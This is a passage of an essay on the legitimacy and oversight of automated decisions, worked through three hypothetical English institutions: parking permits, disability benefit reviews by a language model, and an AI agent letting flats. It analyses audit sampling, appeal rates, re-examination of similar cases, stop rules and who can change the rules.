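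Such rankings are often wrong. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used mobile phone data to find the poorest 29% of rural households and missed 53% of them. He adds that a fully calibrated survey method would have missed about 37%, but would have needed a national register that Togo didn't have.

A charity could reduce the problem by having staff review a random sample from the bottom of the list before the money runs out, and by letting families ask for a review whatever their rank. The law could go further with a benefits office, which owes money to everyone who qualifies and can't use an empty budget as an excuse. It could require the office to start provisional payments if no human has decided a claim within, say, four weeks. Otherwise the office could comply with a ban on automated refusals by leaving people in the queue.

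## Judging three cases from start to finish

The three cases are hypothetical institutions in England that no longer want people to approve their decisions. A city council wants software to renew or refuse residents' parking permits. A national agency wants a language model to review disability benefits and end them for people who no longer qualify. A company that owns 400 flats already has an AI agent managing them. UK law would probably allow the council's and the company's systems if people can contest the results, and would be stricter with the agency because it uses health data.

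| Question | Parking permits | Disability benefit | Flats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the rules? | Elected councillors | Parliament and the minister | Parliament for tenancy law; the agent for the company's own policies |
| Who decides? | Software that checks address and car records | A language model that reads medical evidence | The agent |
| Who reviews before effect? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, though a contested eviction needs a judge |
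| Who hears an appeal? | A council officer | An independent tribunal | A court or tribunal for some disputes; usually nobody for a rejected applicant |
| Who owns and answers? | The council | The minister | The owner, who is the only director |
| What can a person lose? | A parking space, and perhaps £160 in fines | Much of their income | A home, or the chance of one |
| Can they go elsewhere? | Only to private parking | No | It depends on the local market |
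| Who pays first for an error? | The resident | The claimant | The tenant or applicant |
| How does an error come to light? | A refusal letter or a fine | Payments stop | Tenants may notice; rejected applicants may never know |

English law requires every company to have at least one human director, so the owner of the flats can't leave that post empty. But he might never look at what the agent does.

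### Where the accounts of legitimacy disagree

| Account | Parking permits | Ending a disability benefit | Letting flats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impartial rules | Acceptable | Acceptable only if the model applies the statute, not the pattern of past decisions | Acceptable within tenancy law |
| Consent | No real consent, with or without software | No real consent, with or without software | Acceptable for applicants with other choices; doubtful for settled tenants |
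| Public reason | Acceptable | Acceptable only if the agency can justify how it weighs wrong endings against wrong payments | Acceptable if tenancy law is |
| Democratic authorisation | Acceptable while councillors control the rules | Acceptable in principle, if Parliament approves it | Acceptable, unless many landlords share one agent |
| Authority as a service | Probably acceptable | Acceptable only with evidence about people like the claimant | Hardly applies, because the agent serves the owner |

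The permit office is the easiest case. An applicant either lives at the address or doesn't, so the decision takes almost no judgement, and a wrong refusal does limited harm.

Suppose the office wrongly refuses a resident a permit, and she misses the letter, parks as usual and gets a fine. Outside London she can take the fine to an independent adjudicator. But adjudicators have no discretion and can't consider mitigating circumstances, according to the Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026). An adjudicator might uphold the fine because she had no permit, without asking whether she should have had one. The council therefore has to let her appeal against the refusal itself, and cancel any resulting fines.

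The accounts disagree about the disability agency. Weber's followers, defenders of democratic authorisation and Raz could all accept the language model, given the right statute and enough evidence. Susienka and Pasquale would reject even a better model, because they think someone about to lose her income is owed a person who understands what losing it means.

The agency's present decision is easier, because it can automate most of the work without ending anyone's benefit automatically. Officials now decide awards of the UK's main disability benefit. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) covers 2.3 million planned reviews of these awards in England and Wales over five years. The award stayed the same or rose in 78% of them and ended in 16%. Suppose officials spend an hour on each of 100 reviews. If software could confirm the 78 awards that stay or rise,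 the same officials would have about four and a half hours for each of the other 22. The software would confirm fewer in practice, since it would have to refer every doubtful case to an official, and some wrong confirmations would cost taxpayers money. Letting software only confirm awards still seems much better than letting it end them, at least while a wrongly refused claimant waits most of a year for a hearing.

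For the flats, the answer depends on who is dealing with the agent. An applicant who can choose among twenty landlords loses little if one agent rejects her. A tenant who has lived in her flat for six years and has a child at the local school can't leave as easily, so her original agreement justifies less of what the agent now does to her.

Tenancy law provides some of what her consent can't. Since the main changes in the Renters' Rights Act took effect on 1 May 2026 (Ministry of Justice, *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*, 2026), private landlords in England have needed a legal ground to evict. The law binds the company whether a person or an AI agent manages the flats. But if most landlords in the city used the same agent, one rejection could keep someone out of most of the city's rental flats. No single landlord had that power before, so defenders of democratic authorisation would want Parliament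 to decide whether to allow it.

The agent can reasonably arrange viewings, order repairs and collect rent. A person should approve every attempt to evict, because some tenants will move out when the notice arrives and never see a judge. Rejected applicants should be able to ask a person to review the decision. The company also needs insurance or enough capital to pay for its mistakes, since its owner would not normally be liable for its debts.

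### What a clean audit can show

In all three institutions, some decisions would take effect without a human considering them, so something else has to catch the errors. A random audit could do this. By the rule in *Counting the Bandages*, if 300 randomly chosen files are all correct, the error rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence. For an office that makes 100,000 decisions a year, this still allows nearly 1,000 wrong ones. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 files, all correct. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

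A sample of all decisions also provides little information about refusals. If the council refuses 4,000 of its 100,000 applicants, a sample of 300 will contain only about 12 refusals. Even if all 12 were correct, the error rate among refusals could still be as high as 22%, which would mean 880 people wrongly refused. The council should therefore draw 300 files from the refusals alone. At 20 minutes a file, this takes 100 hours, which a city can manage.

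The company with the flats can't check its agent by sampling. If it tries to evict about 12 tenants a year, an auditor could check every case, find nothing wrong, and still be unable to rule out that the agent gets one eviction in five wrong. Sampling only works for decisions that an institution makes in large numbers. When decisions are rare and serious, it is cheaper and safer to have a person make each one.

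In SNAP, the American food aid programme, states check about 50,000 household files a year for wrong payments, and federal officials recheck about half, according to FOX 5 NY's *USDA*. Another audit covers decisions to deny, suspend or end the aid. *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, from FNS, the federal agency that runs the programme, reports an error in 44.5% of these decisions in 2023. Many were faults of notice, procedure or timing, but in 17% the decision itself was inaccurate.

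A sample of 300 from those offices would contain about 50 inaccurate decisions. Software that was wrong in 5% of refusals would fail a 1% test but still do far better than those offices did. An agency should therefore measure its officials' error rate before choosing a limit for the software.

An audit can also count the wrong things. FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger group, points out that if an applicant can't get through to a caseworker for the required interview, the audit records a proper denial. The financial penalties depend only on wrong payments, so a state that refused everyone would have a perfect payment score. (FRAC goes too far when it treats every error in the audit of refusals as a wrongful refusal, since many concern the notice or the procedure.)

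A payment error rate that falls while people are leaving the programme is a warning sign. FRAC reports that Arizona lost half its SNAP caseload between January 2025 and February 2026, and blames states' efforts to reduce payment errors. New eligibility rules may explain part of the drop in caseload. An auditor could find out why people left by phoning a random sample of them.

### How many errors appeals correct

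An institution that makes 100,000 decisions with a 1% error rate wrongs 1,000 people. If one in ten of them appeals and every appeal succeeds, the other 900 get no correction. Even if half of them appealed, 500 people would get none.

The share of people who appeal varies widely between real schemes. The Independent gives figures for traffic fines in London. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, from the health research organisation KFF, covers private health plans under America's public insurance for older people. These plans often have to approve a treatment before they pay for it. The American Hospital Association's summary, *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026), adds the number of refusals. The figures for the UK disability benefit come from DWP and cover reviews that included an assessment.

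| Scheme | Decisions | Share appealed | Result of the appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| London traffic fines, 2024–25 | About 9.5 million fines | 0.5% | 49.4% succeeded |
| American private health plans, 2024 | 4.1 million full or partial refusals | 11.5% | 80.7% succeeded at least partly |
| UK disability benefit reviews, 2021–25 | 2.6 million reviews | 4% | The department conceded 45%; claimants won 80% of those a tribunal decided |

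The disability figure understates how often people appeal when they lose some or all of their benefit, because most of the 2.6 million reviews took nothing away. It also leaves out people who lost the benefit before any assessment.

The health plans come closest to the one-in-ten example. Patients appealed about 470,000 refusals and won at least something in about 380,000 of them, or 80%. Another 3.6 million or so refusals went unchallenged. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of mistakes among the unchallenged refusals was probably lower. But even if it was only 10%, that would be about 360,000 mistakes, nearly as many as appeals corrected.

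When few people appeal and most of them win, either many wronged people don't appeal or only those with the strongest cases do. An institution can tell which by taking a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed and deciding them again. Michigan did something similar when it reviewed its unappealed fraud findings, and it reversed 70% of them.

Appeals probably work better when people can afford to wait for them. In 2020 the US Social Security Administration made 91,284 decisions to end disability payments after medical reviews. SSA's *2020 Medical CDR Report* estimates that 65,113 people will lose their payments after all appeals, which means appeals reverse about 29% of the decisions. People in these reviews can generally choose to keep their payments while they appeal. This may be one reason appeals reverse so many decisions, though the high stakes matter as well.

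In England and Wales a challenge to a decision about the main disability benefit takes about 11 months, according to Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds*. By contrast, the Traffic Penalty Tribunal, which hears drivers' disputes over fines, closes 72% of its cases within 28 days.

### Re-examining similar cases

A successful appeal could help people who never appealed. Suppose 600 of the council's 1,000 wronged residents were refused because the software can't match addresses in divided houses, such as "Flat 2, 14 Mill Road" and "14B Mill Road". One in ten wronged residents appeals. If the office corrects only those cases, 900 people stay wronged. If it also rechecks every refusal at a divided house, it helps the other 540 people with the address problem, and 360 stay wronged.

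This depends on somebody appealing. With 600 people affected, someone almost certainly will. If a fault affects only ten people, and each has a one in ten chance of appealing, there is a 35% chance that none will. So audits and re-examination both tend to miss faults that affect small groups. The council could look for these faults by testing the software on invented applicants with unusual addresses, names or family arrangements.

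Re-examination also fails if the institution leaves it to the people it has wronged. Between March 2024 and February 2026, Croydon, a London borough, collected £7.2 million in fines from six schemes that used cameras to keep through traffic out of residential streets. The High Court then quashed the schemes. Croydon said drivers could apply for refunds on its website (Clarke, *London council raked in over £7 million in two years*). Nine months after the ruling, it had refunded 8.5% of the money (Downes, 2026, *Perry sitting on £6.5m of drivers’ cash from unlawful LTN fines*). Croydon had sent each fine to someone and recorded the payment, so it could presumably have contacted most of these drivers itself. Every institution should publish the share of affected people who have had their money back, as a simple sign of whether re-examination works.

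Repeated appeals on the same ground are another sign. According to Putney.news' *Tribunal cancels £160 Putney Embankment fine over contradictory signs* (2026), a tribunal cancelled a £160 fine in September 2026 because two signs at a turning near the Thames contradicted each other, and the council was adding cameras there at the time. Other drivers had presumably seen the same signs, and if each of them has to win the same argument, the council isn't learning from the appeals it loses.

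An institution can also avoid a ruling by conceding the case. Drivers won 3,519 parking appeals at the Traffic Penalty Tribunal in 2025–26, and councils hadn't contested 2,064 of them. Conceding is often reasonable, because a driver may have sent evidence that the council hadn't seen, but it ends the case without a decision that others can use. An institution that concedes should therefore make the same search for similar cases as it would after a defeat, unless it conceded because of new evidence about that person alone.

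### Deciding in advance when to stop

Re-examination corrects errors after they happen, while a stop rule limits further errors by setting in advance what result will switch the software off. Suppose the council refuses about 1,000 renewals every three months, checks 300 of them, and promises to stop automatic refusals if seven or more of those are wrong. If the true error rate is 1%, a check will stop the system by chance only about once in 100 times. At 3%, a check has about an 84% chance of stopping it, and at 5% it almost certainly will.

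The council should choose the number before it sees any results, because a manager who has already dismissed the clerks will find reasons to think that nine errors are acceptable. It also has to decide what happens after the system is stopped. Stopping is much easier when leaving things as they are does little harm. Old permits could stay valid until a person has checked the renewal, the disability agency could keep paying, and the company could suspend new eviction notices.

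SNAP has a preset limit on payment errors, but exceeding it doesn't halt the programme. Congress set the limit at 6%, and the national rate for 2025 was 10.62%, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026). Grocery Dive reports that all but ten states were above the limit. A state at or above it has to write a plan to correct the causes, according to USDA (2025), and from 2027 states with high error rates will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. Halting food aid would not be a sensible response to errors, so the programme needs some other penalty, but making states pay gives them a reason to refuse doubtful applicants.

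A stop rule fails when an institution passes the limit and carries on, or raises the limit afterwards. It can also fail because no one is left to take over. The council could test whether its staff are able to take over by switching the software off for a day every few months and counting how many applications they get through.

### A person to complain to

Most corrections happen before a case reaches a tribunal. In 2024–25 Southend issued 78,540 parking and traffic fines, and drivers informally challenged 25,095 of them. Southend City Council's *Annual parking and enforcement report 2024* shows that the council cancelled 6,405 fines at that stage and another 2,151 after formal complaints. Only 54 cases reached the tribunal, where the council lost seven and didn't contest 17. The council therefore cancelled about 350 times as many fines before the tribunal stage as drivers overturned there.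 It probably cancelled some of them out of leniency, which adjudicators can't do.

A route staffed by people is therefore worth more to most people than a right to go to court. It has to be open to people who struggle with websites, as the Traffic Penalty Tribunal's is. About 95% of the tribunal's users appeal entirely online, but it also accepts appeals by post and helps people by phone. The company with the flats would need at least a phone number that reaches someone who can order a repair or withdraw a notice.

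Staff on such a route can become an obstacle if they reject complaints by habit. In Lewisham, another London borough, council staff authorise the replies to formal complaints. Lewisham Council's *Parking Annual Report 2024-25* shows that the council didn't contest 309 of 1,108 appeals, up from 141 of 1,050 the year before. Drivers may have sent new evidence, or the council may have become quicker to admit mistakes. But staff may also have rejected complaints they wouldn't defend in front of an adjudicator.

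DWP's figures raise the same worry. Claimants must ask the department to reconsider before they can appeal, and in disability benefit reviews it changed 28% of the decisions it reconsidered. It then conceded 45% of the appeals that followed and lost most of the ones that a tribunal decided. If so many decisions are conceded or overturned once claimants appeal to an outside body, the first look is probably too shallow. People made these decisions, so adding people to an automated system won't fix the problem by itself.

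### Someone who can change the rules

An appeal doesn't help someone when the institution has correctly applied a bad rule. Suppose the council gives permits only to people whose names are on the council tax bill, and so refuses a carer who stays with her father five nights a week. The software made no mistake, so the audit will find no error and the stop rule won't be triggered. Only the councillors can help her, by changing the rule.

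In Croydon, this power failed even though an elected politician held it. Jason Perry had criticised the traffic schemes in opposition and said he would remove them. After he became mayor in 2022 he kept them, because the previous administration had built the expected fines into its budgets. The judge found that the main purpose of making the schemes permanent was to protect this income. A budget that depends on money from penalties or refusals is therefore a warning sign that people can look for before any harm is done.

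A minister can change how the agency reviews awards, and the owner of the flats can change the agent's policies, but both have a financial reason to leave mistakes uncorrected. Every benefit the agency ends saves money, and the owner profits if the agent keeps too much of a tenant's deposit. Tenants can't vote the owner out, so they depend on Parliament and the courts to limit what he may do.

People who can change a rule also need to be able to make the software follow it. A council that rents its software might vote to admit live-in carers and then wait eight months for the supplier's next update. To avoid this, the council could write a deadline for rule changes into the contract. It could then submit ten invented applications from live-in carers on the day the new rule takes effect. If the software refuses any of them, the councillors will know that it isn't yet applying the new rule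 correctly.
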